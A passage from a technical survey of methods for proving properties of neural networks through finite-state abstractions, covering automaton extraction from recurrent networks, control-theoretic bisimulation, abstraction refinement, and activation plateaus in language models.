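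Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000) point out in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* that the noise must have a limit. Gaussian noise occasionally takes very large values, and under such noise there are finite automata that no recurrent network can imitate reliably. They design networks that imitate a given automaton on inputs of any length. They divide each neuron's output range into low, forbidden and high intervals, as engineers do with voltages in digital circuits, and choose the weights so that no neuron's output ever enters the forbidden interval.

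### Networks that cannot correct errors

Some recurrent networks cannot contract in the directions that separate their states. An affine network reads each symbol by multiplying its state by a matrix and adding a vector, both of which may depend on the symbol but not on the current state. Mamba and several other designs for processing long texts are affine. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove that such a network cannot both store its states exactly and correct errors between them.

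Suppose that some string of symbols should leave every state unchanged, as two 1s do in the parity automaton. If the network represents two of the states by vectors a and b, and the string acts as h′ = Ah + v, then a = Aa + v and b = Ab + v. Subtracting gives A(a − b) = a − b, so A also leaves any error in the direction of a − b unchanged. Here λ is 1, so the condition above allows no positive error.

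A proof for strings of limited length may still be possible, since small errors take time to add up. If each step adds an error of at most e, the states remain distinct for about d/(2e) steps, where d is the distance between them. Chung and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000, counting a length as passed if accuracy was at least 90%. Both networks with state-dependent updates, one of them an ordinary tanh network, passed at 1,000 on all three tasks. On the hardest task, tracking the order of three objects as they were rearranged, one of the 11 affine networks passed at 1,000 and none of the others got beyond 400. The successful affine network may have had a very small error per step, so its score does not contradict the theorem.

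Training can also encourage contraction. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added noise to the inputs of 20 tanh neurons during training. The noise passes through to the output where tanh is steep but nearly disappears where it is flat, so the active neurons moved to the flat ends and took values close to −1 or 1. On one task the activations formed eight compact clusters. After training on strings of at most 100 characters, the network stayed accurate on strings of a million, and it returned to its clusters within a few steps when the researchers disturbed it.

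These were measurements on samples. The task had three input symbols, so a proof would need 24 checks, one for each pairing of a cluster with a symbol, like the six for the latch. Each check would involve 20 neurons instead of one. If every coordinate can deviate by r, the input to a neuron can deviate by r times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. With a sum of 10, the contraction factor is about 10 where tanh is steepest, but only about 0.1 if the neuron's input stays above 3 or below −3, where the slope is at most 0.01. The flat ends of tanh would therefore make such a proof feasible.

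### Finite models in control theory

Control engineers have studied the same problem for physical systems that they want to combine with digital controllers. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007) prove in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* that a finite model exists for every incrementally stable system with a bounded state space. Incremental stability means that two copies of the system that receive the same input approach each other, wherever they start.

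Their model is approximately bisimilar to the system. For a chosen precision ε, the model can match every move of the system with one that ends within ε of it, and the system can match every move of the model in the same way. The abstraction built from cells guarantees only the first direction, which is enough for safety. With both directions, a counterexample in the model also corresponds to a real run of the system, to within ε. To prove safety, the checker has to show that the model stays more than ε away from anything unsafe.

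Pola and colleagues lay a grid of points with spacing η over the state space and let the model move between grid points. Their theorem requires

β + μ + η/2 ≤ ε,

where β is the largest distance that can remain after one time step between two copies that started ε apart. The term μ allows for approximating the input, and η/2 is the greatest distance, measured along any one coordinate, to the nearest grid point. This has the same form as the condition for cells: β corresponds to λr, and the other two terms are errors. Language models read tokens from a finite list, so μ would be zero.

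One example is a pendulum with friction, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, each between −1 and 1. With a precision of 0.25 and a spacing of 0.4, the three terms are 0.024, 0.024 and 0.2. They add up to 0.248, just within the limit of 0.25. The finite model has only 25 states because friction removes about 90% of any difference between two states in a single time step, and because a precision of 0.25 is coarse.

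The theorem also applies to the latch with weight 0.9. Its λ is never more than 0.9, so for a precision of 0.05 the grid spacing can be 0.01, which gives 201 grid points from −1 to 1. The two original cells failed, but this larger finite model works, and it also shows h drifting towards 0 on a long run of 0s.

By contrast, the original latch is not incrementally stable. Two copies that start at 0.01 and −0.01 and read only 0s end up near 0.995 and −0.995. Any device that stores a symbol indefinitely must violate the global condition, because two copies that hold different symbols have to stay apart while they read the same input. Pola and colleagues note that it is enough for nearby points to approach each other. The original latch satisfies this weaker condition inside its two cells but not around 0, so the proof depends on the network never entering that region. Some such restriction is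 necessary in general. Pola and colleagues describe a system in which every distance grows exponentially, and show that no model with a countable number of states can follow it at any precision.

A network that reads symbols also closely resembles what control theory calls a switched system, in which an outside signal selects which of several rules applies at each step, just as each token selects a different update. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) extends the method to these systems and notes that switching between stable rules can produce an unstable system. For example, suppose one rule turns (a, b) into (2b, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2a). Applying either rule twice gives (0, 0). But if the two alternate from (1, 0), starting with the second, the state goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on, growing without limit. The contraction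 therefore has to hold for every token under the same measure of distance, and checking that the network is stable on each token separately is not enough.

### The cost of a grid

If each state variable has a range of length 1, a grid with spacing 0.1 has 10 cells per variable and 10^d cells in d dimensions. A pendulum has two state variables, so its grid has 100 cells. A system with six has a million, about as many states as seemed manageable by plain enumeration in 2009. An activation in Qwen2-0.5B has 896 dimensions, so even this coarse grid would have 10⁸⁹⁶ cells. Halving the spacing would multiply that number by 2⁸⁹⁶.

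Cells of different sizes can help where a system needs fine detail in only a few places, and *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) develops finite models at several resolutions. But near-discrete states are attractive mainly because they might remove the need to cover the space at all. If the cells around the clusters are closed, the number of cells depends on the number of clusters rather than the volume of the space.

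A recurrent model with 1,000 cells and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would still need 50 million checks, although a verifier might need fewer if it grouped similar tokens. Each check would be an ordinary neural-network verification problem over a small region, where bounds are tightest.

In a transformer, the same condition would apply from one layer to the next, leaving aside the number of positions that attention brings in. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an error carries over unless that output counteracts it. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so λ can be above 1 if the cells at later layers are larger and still don't overlap. If errors grow by half at each layer, the cells after 12 layers must be about 130 times as wide as at the start.

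### Refining the cells after a false alarm

A verifier can start with coarse cells and refine them as needed. In the method that Clarke and colleagues introduced, it uses false alarms to find where the model needs more detail. When the model checker reports a path to an unsafe state, the verifier tries to reproduce the path in the original system. If it succeeds, the violation is real. If it fails, the verifier finds the shortest part of the path that cannot happen, splits the last abstract state in that part to remove the false path, and starts again.

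The bad cells from the sampling example, [−0.1, 1] and [−1, −0.1), show how this works. Suppose that the latch starts at 0.95 and reads only 0s, and the property is that h never falls below −0.1. The sound model has a transition from the first cell to the second, so the checker reports a violation. Running the network from 0.95 shows that the violation is false, so the verifier splits the first cell at 0.9. The starting point is now in [0.9, 1], which maps into itself when the input is 0, and this proves the property.

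Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that leaves the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, so they use a fast method that may split more than necessary. They tested it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), which two versions of an existing checker had failed to verify. After three rounds of refinement, their program found a subtle error in the design.

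In a finite system, refinement must eventually stop, because at worst every state ends up in its own cell. When activations are real numbers, it may never stop. Suppose the weight is 0.9 and the verifier must prove that h never becomes negative when the network starts at 0.95 and reads only 0s. The property is true, but if the verifier splits off [0.9, 1], the state leaves that cell at the next step. It also eventually leaves [0.5, 1], [0.1, 1] and every other cell whose lower end is above 0. The verifier could keep splitting forever unless it happened to split exactly at 0. No algorithm can solve this problem for all recurrent networks. Bollig's lecture notes include a theorem that it is undecidable whether such a network accepts any string at all.

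### Merging neurons instead of activations

Another kind of abstraction keeps the numbers continuous but makes the network smaller. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. So if the smaller network's output never exceeds a limit, the original's doesn't either.

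Consider

y = relu(x₁ − 2x₂) + relu(4x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1.

Raising either neuron's value raises y, so the verifier can replace both neurons with one that takes the larger of the two weights for each input. Since 4 is larger than 1 and −1 is larger than −2, this gives 2·relu(4x₁ − x₂). The merged network's largest output is 8, which proves that y is at most 10 but not that y is at most 6. The merged network gives 8 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but the original gives 5 there, so the violation is a false alarm and the verifier splits the merged neuron back into two.

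In a larger network, raising a neuron's value may raise the output along one connection and lower it along another. Elboher and colleagues split such neurons into up to four copies, each with outgoing weights of one sign and a consistent effect on the output. They then merge only copies of the same type within a layer. The merged neuron takes the largest incoming weights if raising its value raises the output, and the smallest if raising its value lowers the output. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

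The method was tested with the solver Marabou on the aircraft-collision networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each. On 90 problems with a 20-hour limit, Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. On 900 robustness problems, it solved 893 alone but only 805 with merging. Merging was much faster on most of the robustness problems it solved, with a median time of 0.026 seconds against 15 for Marabou alone. The advantage depends on how much detail a property requires, and repeated refinement can use up the time the smaller network saved.

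Merging neurons does not produce an automaton, and the method as tested covers only a single pass through a ReLU network. It could still speed up checks on individual cells, because neurons that differ over the whole activation space may behave alike inside a small region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a related method that merges neurons with similar bounds, and those bounds narrow as the input region shrinks.

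*DeepAbstract* (2020) chooses which neurons to merge by comparing their values on sample inputs. It uses the samples only for this choice, and a separate step extends a proof about the smaller network to the original. The same approach could work for cells, with samples used to choose the clusters and a verifier used to prove the transitions.

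## What did extracting automata from recurrent networks show?

Researchers have extracted finite automata from trained recurrent networks since the early 1990s. On small tasks, they often recover exactly the automaton that produced the training data. In nearly every case, though, they have tested whether the network and the automaton agree but haven't proved it. The few proofs are about hand-designed networks, or about the extracted automaton rather than the network it came from.

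### Grids and clusters

Omlin and Giles published one of the oldest methods in 1996. It divides the range of every neuron into q equal intervals, so a network with n neurons has qⁿ cells. A program then explores the cells outwards from the network's starting state:

1. It makes the cell that contains the starting state the first state of the automaton, and stores the starting vector.
2. From each stored vector, it runs the network for one step on every symbol and records a transition to whichever cell the result falls in.
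3. If that cell is new, it adds the cell as a state and stores the vector that reached it.
4. When no new cells turn up, it merges states that behave alike on every further input.

The program finds the right two-state automaton for the latch from the previous section by running the network six times, using two intervals and a start at 0.95. Each run covers a single vector, whereas each of the proof's six calculations covered a whole cell.

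The number of cells soon becomes unmanageable as neurons are added. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 neurons, which have 256 cells if q is 2. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried the same setting on larger networks, the smallest of which had 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. The exploration did not finish in 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states. They covered almost no strings of length 1,000. Their accuracy on the strings they did cover was often above 99%, but Weiss and colleagues suspect that the grid was so fine that nearly every vector was in its own cell.

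Clustering divides the network's state space according to where the activations lie. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the network on many strings, records the state vector after every symbol and chooses a number of clusters, k. The k-means algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton.

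Vectors in one cluster may go to different clusters on the same symbol, and researchers usually resolve this by majority vote. If 970 vectors in a cluster go to B and 30 go to C, the automaton gets only the transition to B. A sound model would need both transitions, and the 30 exceptions may be the ones that lead to a failure. Researchers also have to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance, and too small a k merges states that the network keeps separate.

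### Learning an automaton by queries

Weiss and colleagues avoided fixing the partition in advance by using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* defines states by the network's verdicts rather than its activations. Two strings lead to the same state if the network always gives both the same verdict when the same ending is added to each. For example, if a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s, then 1 and 111 lead to the same state, but 1 and 11 do not, because the network rejects 1 and accepts 11 even before any ending is added.

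L* needs answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string, which takes one run. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if not, for a string on which they differ. Weiss and colleagues expected an exact answer to be intractable, so they approximated it with a second automaton, built from a partition of the network's state vectors:

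1. The partition starts as a single cell. The program explores it as in the grid method, with one vector per cell.
2. It follows both automata in parallel until two strings end in the same cell but in different states of the L* automaton.
3. Some ending distinguishes those two states, so the program adds it to both strings and runs the network on the results.
4. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, L* receives the string as a counterexample and revises its proposal. Otherwise the network does treat the two strings differently, and the program splits the cell to separate their vectors.

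In the parity example, the empty string and 1 both begin in the single cell, but L* puts them in different states. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so the program splits the cell.

Each split normally adds only one cell, so the partition stays small even when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions. The first split instead cuts the space along ten dimensions, making up to 1,024 cells, to keep the process from stopping too early with a tiny, wrong automaton.

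This looks much like the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues, but the abstraction is not sound, because each cell's transitions come from one vector. The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out. Weiss and colleagues state that this agreement does not guarantee that the automata match the network. Both automata can contain the same mistake. In one experiment the two automata agreed, but the resulting two-state machine matched the network poorly.

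The method nonetheless worked well on small tasks. The Tomita grammars, a common benchmark, are seven simple sets of strings of 0s and 1s, such as the strings without three 0s in a row. An automaton needs at most five states to recognize any one of them. The method took under two seconds to recover each grammar from a network with two layers of 100 neurons. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on the languages of randomly generated automata, and the method recovered the exact language in 36 cases.

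Tests like these could amount to a proof if there were a limit on the number of states, but a trained network comes with no such limit. Marzouk cites a result that if two automata with k states each accept different sets of strings, they must differ on some string of at most 2k − 1 symbols. If someone knew that a network behaved like an automaton with at most five states, checking all 1,023 strings of up to nine 0s and 1s would establish which automaton it was.

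### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

The query method can prove that a network is wrong, but not that it is correct. The program runs the network on each counterexample string before reporting it, so any error it reports is real.

Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple e-mail addresses. It made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The search then found, with a 1.6-second query, that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network also accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling for 400 seconds found no errors. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, produced an automaton that rejected every string.

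The query method did not produce a useful automaton for this network either. The last automaton it produced had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. A network can therefore score perfectly on a simple task without having the simple set of states one would expect from the task.

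Balanced parentheses are a harder case, since no finite automaton can recognise them at every depth of nesting. Every automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The search reached depth 8, compared with 2 or 3 for random sampling. It also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had classified about 44,600 training strings correctly.

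### Transducers for real words

Most extraction experiments use artificial languages, but Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) used real words in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. A transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads, such as one that turns "run" and a tag for the third person singular into "runs". Ginn and colleagues trained recurrent networks on such pairs, clustered the state vectors with k-means and split any cluster with conflicting transitions. During training they penalised weight matrices that stretch differences between vectors, which encourages the contraction required for stable cells.

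The transducers inflected between 38% and 99% of words kept out of training correctly, depending on the language. They did worse at predicting pronunciation, with 6% to 60% correct. For that task, a network that reads from left to right has to choose a sound for the c in "cat" or "cent" before it sees the next letter. For Cebuano inflection, the extracted transducer was exactly as accurate as one written by hand but had 280 states instead of 30.

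These figures compare the transducer with the correct answers, so they do not measure how closely it follows the network. The method also deletes conflicting transitions that occur less often than a threshold. This makes sense for building a fast spelling or inflection tool, where a few errors are acceptable, but it removes rare behaviour that a model must keep to be sound for verification.

In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici also extracted state machines from a network trained on a language prediction task. They aimed to describe in detail how the network works rather than prove a property of it.

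### Kolen's objection

All these methods return an automaton with finitely many states, whether or not the network itself has such states. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objects that the observer's way of measuring the network can create the automaton. The paper cites work by Giles, by Watrous and Kuhn, and by Cleeremans and their colleagues, who had all extracted automata from the paths that network states follow.

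A network with one number as its state shows how this can happen. Let

h′ = (h + x)/2, with x equal to 0 or 1 and h starting at 0.

This network stores its whole input as the binary digits of h, with the latest symbol first. After 1, 0, 1, for instance, h is 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. Dividing the range of h into halves gives a clean automaton with two states, because the half containing h shows the last symbol. Quarters show the last two symbols and give four states, and 1,024 intervals give 1,024 states. No conflicts arise at any resolution, but the network's states do not cluster, and there is no basis in the network for choosing one number of states over another.

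It is false to explain the network by saying it has two states, but the two-state automaton still works as a model for a proof if the network's output depends only on whether h is at least 1/2. If the output changes at 0.3 instead, the lower cell contains both kinds of output, and the automaton can't be used to predict which will occur. A proof can use any partition, as long as someone proves the transitions for whole cells and each cell determines whether the property holds.

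The other condition in *Fool's Gold*, sensitivity to the starting point, is a more serious problem for a proof. Under the rule h′ = 1 − |2h − 1|, small differences double at almost every step, so a difference of one millionth can grow to cover the whole range in about 20 steps. One sampled path is then a poor guide to paths that start nearby, and a finite model has to include so many possible transitions that it may be too imprecise to prove anything useful.

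Some networks also use continuous values to do things that no finite automaton can. Wiles, Blair and Bodén's *Representation Beyond Finite States* describes networks that learned to predict languages no finite automaton can recognise, and that generalised in ways that fall outside the automaton framework. An extraction method applied to such a network would still return an automaton, but it would be correct only for strings up to some length or depth of nesting.

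### What noise changes

Casey's theorem from the previous section partly answers this. When a recurrent network reliably imitates an automaton despite bounded noise, its separate regions are not merely the observer's invention. The halving network does not meet this condition. After a long run of 1s followed by a 0, h is just below 1/2, and after a long run of 0s followed by a 1, it is at 1/2 or just above. A tiny error in h could therefore cause even the most recent symbol to be misread.

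Maass and Orponen proved a related result in 1998. With even slight noise of common kinds, a network whose state stays within bounds can reliably recognise only languages that a finite automaton can recognise. Such a network therefore cannot reliably store an unlimited history in ever finer digits of its state. The result does not guarantee that the automaton is small, and neither theorem shows that a particular trained network is reliable.

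In work separate from their extraction method, Omlin and Giles wrote a given automaton directly into a network's weights. They proved that if the weights are strong enough, the neurons stay near their intended high or low values on strings of any length. Carrasco and colleagues later did the same for other kinds of recurrent network. These proofs apply to continuous networks, but they depend on weights the designer chose for the purpose.

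Das and Mozer tried to train a network to have discrete states. They modeled each state vector as one of a finite set of true states plus noise, and used a clustering step inside the network to estimate the true state during training.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise during training and obtained eight clusters that did not depend on a grid or a preset number of groups, which answers part of Kolen's objection. Without the noise, a typical neuron's values spread over the whole range from −1 to 1. The researchers tabulated the transitions between the clusters and merged equivalent clusters. The result was the smallest correct automaton for the task, one of the Tomita grammars, with five states.

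They found the same pattern on addition in base 4, where a single neuron fed back into the network and seemed to hold the carry. In the test on strings of a million symbols, they trained 20 networks per task and ran each on 100 strings. A standard gated network, trained without the noise, began to fail on the Tomita task at around 300,000 symbols. The test gives strong evidence that the networks trained with noise are stable, but it doesn't prove it.

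### From clusters to programs

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) converted clustered states into Python programs. Their system, MIPS, searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task with perfect test accuracy, and it simplifies that network's weights. It then groups the state vectors into clusters and tries to label the clusters with bits or whole numbers.

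For a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded vectors fell into four tight clusters, enough for two bits. One bit turned out to be the digit to output and the other the carry. Given the carry b and the next two digits c and d, the resulting program computes

new digit = b XOR c XOR d,
new carry = 1 if at least two of b, c and d are 1.

This is the usual way of adding by hand. When the states represent whole numbers, the clusters are evenly spaced. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5n + 0.2 for n = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can replace each value with its n and search for a formula.

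MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks involving lists of bits or integers. Some failures were near misses, where noise put a few wrong entries in the transition table, so no simple formula fitted it. On other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used a continuous quantity, so there were no discrete states to find. Every task had a network with perfect test accuracy, so the failures came from the extraction.

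The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the addition program is correct for any binary numbers. The proof covers the program, but only tests support the claim that the network computes the same function. Anyone who wants the guarantee would therefore need to run the program instead of the network, which is an attractive option when the program is a few lines long.

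### Putting discrete states into the network

A researcher can also change the network to make its memory fully discrete. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) did this with networks that play Atari games. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, on the state vectors recorded during play. Its middle layer had 64 or 128 units and rounded each unit's value to −1, 0 or 1. They trained a second autoencoder on the features that the game-playing network extracts from the screen.

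They then inserted both autoencoders into the original network, so that its memory and its representation of the screen had to pass through the rounded codes. Where this hurt performance, they trained the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they recorded which codes followed which and merged equivalent ones. The results below are for the best-scoring version of each game's network.

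| Game | Memory codes seen | States after merging | Original score | Score with rounded codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26 | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Space Invaders | 1,931 | 6 | 1,820 | 1,430 |
| Breakout | 1,898 | 8 | 773 | 423 |

Sixty-four units with three possible values each can form about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, so the networks used a tiny fraction of them. The Pong player did not need memory, since its next state depended only on the current screen. The Bowling player repeated a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

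The loss in Breakout came from a rare situation. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the modified network never pressed it. The autoencoder had too few training examples of that moment to reconstruct it well. The average error was small even though the network failed completely in this one state, and a safety property might depend on such a state.

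Koul and colleagues built the table of transitions from observed play, so the final automaton has only been tested, not proved correct. But rounding the memory makes a proof easier, because a transition from one code to the next is a single computation, whereas a transition between cells is a claim about every point in a region. For Pong, 373 memory codes and 372 screen codes make about 139,000 combinations. A computer could run all of them, adding any new memory codes that appeared. A proof would still have to establish which screen codes can occur, which is again a question about a continuous network.

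Without such a proof, a verifier would have to allow for every possible code. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) uses the same kind of bottleneck in a planning method and defines every combination of the units' values as a memory state. That is manageable only with a few units. Eight three-valued units give 6,561 combinations, and 20 give about 3.5 billion.

### Proofs about extracted controllers

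*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) came closer to a proof about a trained network. Its networks work on a grid of symbols, and at each step they read one square, write a symbol there and move. The researchers trained them on records of what an expert program read, wrote and did next, without showing the program's internal states. For binary addition they used 25 such records, with numbers of at most three digits. Several networks then added 5,000-digit numbers correctly. In decimal, adding two numbers made up entirely of 9s took about 50 million consecutive correct steps.

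To extract a controller, they record state vectors from many runs and join any two closer than a distance ε. Each connected group becomes a state of the controller. The program merges states to remove conflicting transitions, and if that leads to a contradiction, it halves ε and starts again. In a variant of the network, the transitions are probabilistic, and the program selects the most probable one each time.

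Eight proofs show that extracted controllers do exactly what the expert program does on inputs of any length. The tasks include addition, multiplication and simulating any Turing machine (a general model of a computer) that works on binary input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs. A conventional program checks the finite list of transitions, and induction extends the result to runs of any length.

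Testing alone could not have achieved this. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that matches the expert on every binary addition within the training lengths but stops too early on longer numbers. The correct controller has 11 states. They also proved that no algorithm can compute, for any two such controllers, an input length up to which testing would be enough. The 2k − 1 limit for ordinary automata does not apply because these controllers can use the grid as unlimited memory.

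Extending the proofs from the controllers to the networks requires a further assumption. For the clustering method, it is that no future run will ever depart from the extracted transitions. The evidence is that the set of transitions stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. For the version with probabilities, the assumption is that the state always stays close to the single state it should be in. If the total deviation never exceeds ε, and rounding changes each score by at most ρ, the network's actions match the controller's as long as

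μ > ε + 2ρ,

where μ is the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other.

This condition resembles the one for cells, and ε is hard to establish for runs of unlimited length. During training, the probabilities of the second most probable transitions fell to around 10⁻⁷. If that much probability leaked at every step without correction, the leaks could total 1 after 10 million steps, and a 5,000-digit addition can take more steps than that. Longer training with a stronger penalty pushed the probabilities down to the smallest positive numbers the computer could store, so errors in any practical run are very unlikely. But the update is linear in the state, so the limit that Chung and colleagues proved for affine networks applies. If a string of symbols should return each of two states to itself, the network cannot correct errors between them.

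### Statistical guarantees for recurrent policies

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimated how often a network misbehaves instead of building a finite model of it. They consider extracting automata impractical for larger networks because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They also prove that measuring the unsafe set of states exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

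Their method, RNN-ProVe, applies to agents that move through a small grid world or push boxes together. For a given position, it asks what share of the memory states that the agent could have there would lead to an unwanted action, such as hitting an obstacle. The program draws random memory vectors and uses a trained classifier to discard those that no real history would produce. It then runs the agent's network on the rest. To estimate a share to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

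N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

of these remaining vectors, plus an allowance for the classifier's mistakes.

RNN-ProVe samples memory states and uses a classifier to identify the feasible ones. On an 8 × 8 grid, it estimated that 13.4% of the feasible states led to a violation, with a margin of about one percentage point at 99% confidence. An exact method based on linear bounds, using the same classifier, gave 13.0%, but it took 1,050 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for sampling. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method did not finish in 45 minutes. Without the classifier, the sampling estimate for the 8 × 8 grid rose to 21%, because many of the sampled states could never occur.

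The same problem affects any finite model that covers too much of the activation space. States that no input can reach may produce false alarms, and the 21% figure suggests how common these can be even in a network with a memory of eight numbers. A proof would have to exclude unreachable states with certainty, for example by showing that the reachable ones lie in a closed set of cells. Here a classifier excludes them, so the guarantee holds only if the examples used to measure the classifier's accuracy are representative.

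The result is also a share of memory states by volume, which may differ from the chance of a failure in use. It suits common failures better than rare ones. By the formula above, a margin of error of one in a million at 99% confidence would take about 2.6 trillion samples. Even then, the classifier's error rate, at best 0.01% in these experiments, would be 100 times that margin.

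## Do language models have near-discrete states?

The recurrent networks that formed clean clusters had learned small artificial tasks. Language models learn from ordinary text, for which nobody has a correct automaton to compare them with, so researchers have to look for discreteness indirectly. They have found that a model's output often barely changes across a wide range of activations and then changes abruptly. But the activations do not seem to gather in a few tight clusters. When researchers know what a model should be tracking, its activations often represent it on a continuous scale.

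### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

In the interpolation experiment by Janiak and colleagues, let A and B be the two prompts' first-layer activations at the last token. For 50 values of α from 0 to 1, the researchers replaced A with A + α(B − A) and computed

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F gives the activation after the last layer.

In Qwen2-0.5B, d stayed nearly flat, jumped, and stayed nearly flat again for the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word. For two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", d rose in almost a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that the mist and dust prompts share a region. But their curves show d(α) as a fraction of d(1), so a straight line shows only that the output changes at a steady rate. A checker that treated the region as one state would have to allow for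 all the outputs in it.

The next experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books to test Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so the architecture alone does not produce the effect.

Steeper curves could mean that the borders between regions get sharper or that models form more regions. Colour maps of OLMo-7B suggest that both may happen. Each map covers the plane through three activations, and the colour at each point shows which of their three outputs the model's output resembles. The colours blend smoothly early in training but later form solid patches with narrow borders, and a few patches seem to split. Sharper borders would make a finite model easier to build, but more regions would make it bigger.

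The regions seem much larger than the cases a branch-and-bound verifier creates by fixing neurons as on or off. Between two unrelated prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of comparable switches flipped while the output jumped only once.

However, a line or a plane covers almost none of an 896-dimensional space, and the number of regions is unknown. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they do not explain why.

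### What produces the plateaus

Researchers now often call the flat stretches activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced them through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the flat parts a little flatter and the jump a little sharper. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held the output of every feedforward part at its average over the interpolation. Doing the same to the attention outputs made little difference, and a version of the model without normalization still had plateaus.

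This is mildly encouraging for verification, because attention and normalization are especially hard to bound. But the experiment changed only the last token, which limits how much attention could have contributed.

The plateaus also look like the contraction that a closed set of cells needs. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured how far an activation x lies from each of the two original activations at the same layer:

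‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖).

If this fraction falls from 0.25 at an early layer to 0.05 at a late one, the point has moved closer to A relative to B. Its absolute distance from A may still have grown if A and B moved apart. For a transformer, relative contraction could be enough, because the cells may grow from layer to layer. But the measurements follow single lines between chosen prompts, and some pairs had no plateau.

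### How far a plateau extends

*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports plateaus in models from six families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The models include Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception may have depended on the method or on the version of Gemma. The researchers rotated an activation in a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, instead of moving it towards another prompt's activation. They recorded the angle at which a late layer first responded by more than a set amount.

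Some of the directions had a known meaning. For gender, for instance, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then tested mixtures of two directions. Let a and b be the two components of the smallest shift that breaks the plateau, each as a fraction of the shift needed in that direction alone. The results fitted the curve

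aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

On this scale, if p is 2, the model responds only to the overall size of the shift. If p is larger, a shift along a mixture of directions has to be larger than a shift along either one alone. The average p was 2.42 for meaningful directions and 2.03 for random ones. The difference is small, since an even mixture needs a shift only about 6% larger at 2.42 than at 2. The researchers take the difference as a sign that the network suppresses small errors while letting meaningful signals through.

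For a proof, the nearest edge of the plateau matters more than the typical one. The same study used directions that an optimiser had found by maximising the model's response, and a ball-shaped cell would have to end before the plateau breaks in the worst of these directions. The response strength also varied substantially between prompts, and the published curves are medians over 30 prompts.

### One cluster for each next token?

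A plateau shows how the network responds to activations, but it doesn't show where activations from real text lie. In image classifiers that train for long enough, the last-layer activations for all pictures of one class converge towards a single point. Researchers call this neural collapse. Such collapse would be ideal for a finite model. A language model also predicts a class, the next token, so its activations might collapse in the same way.

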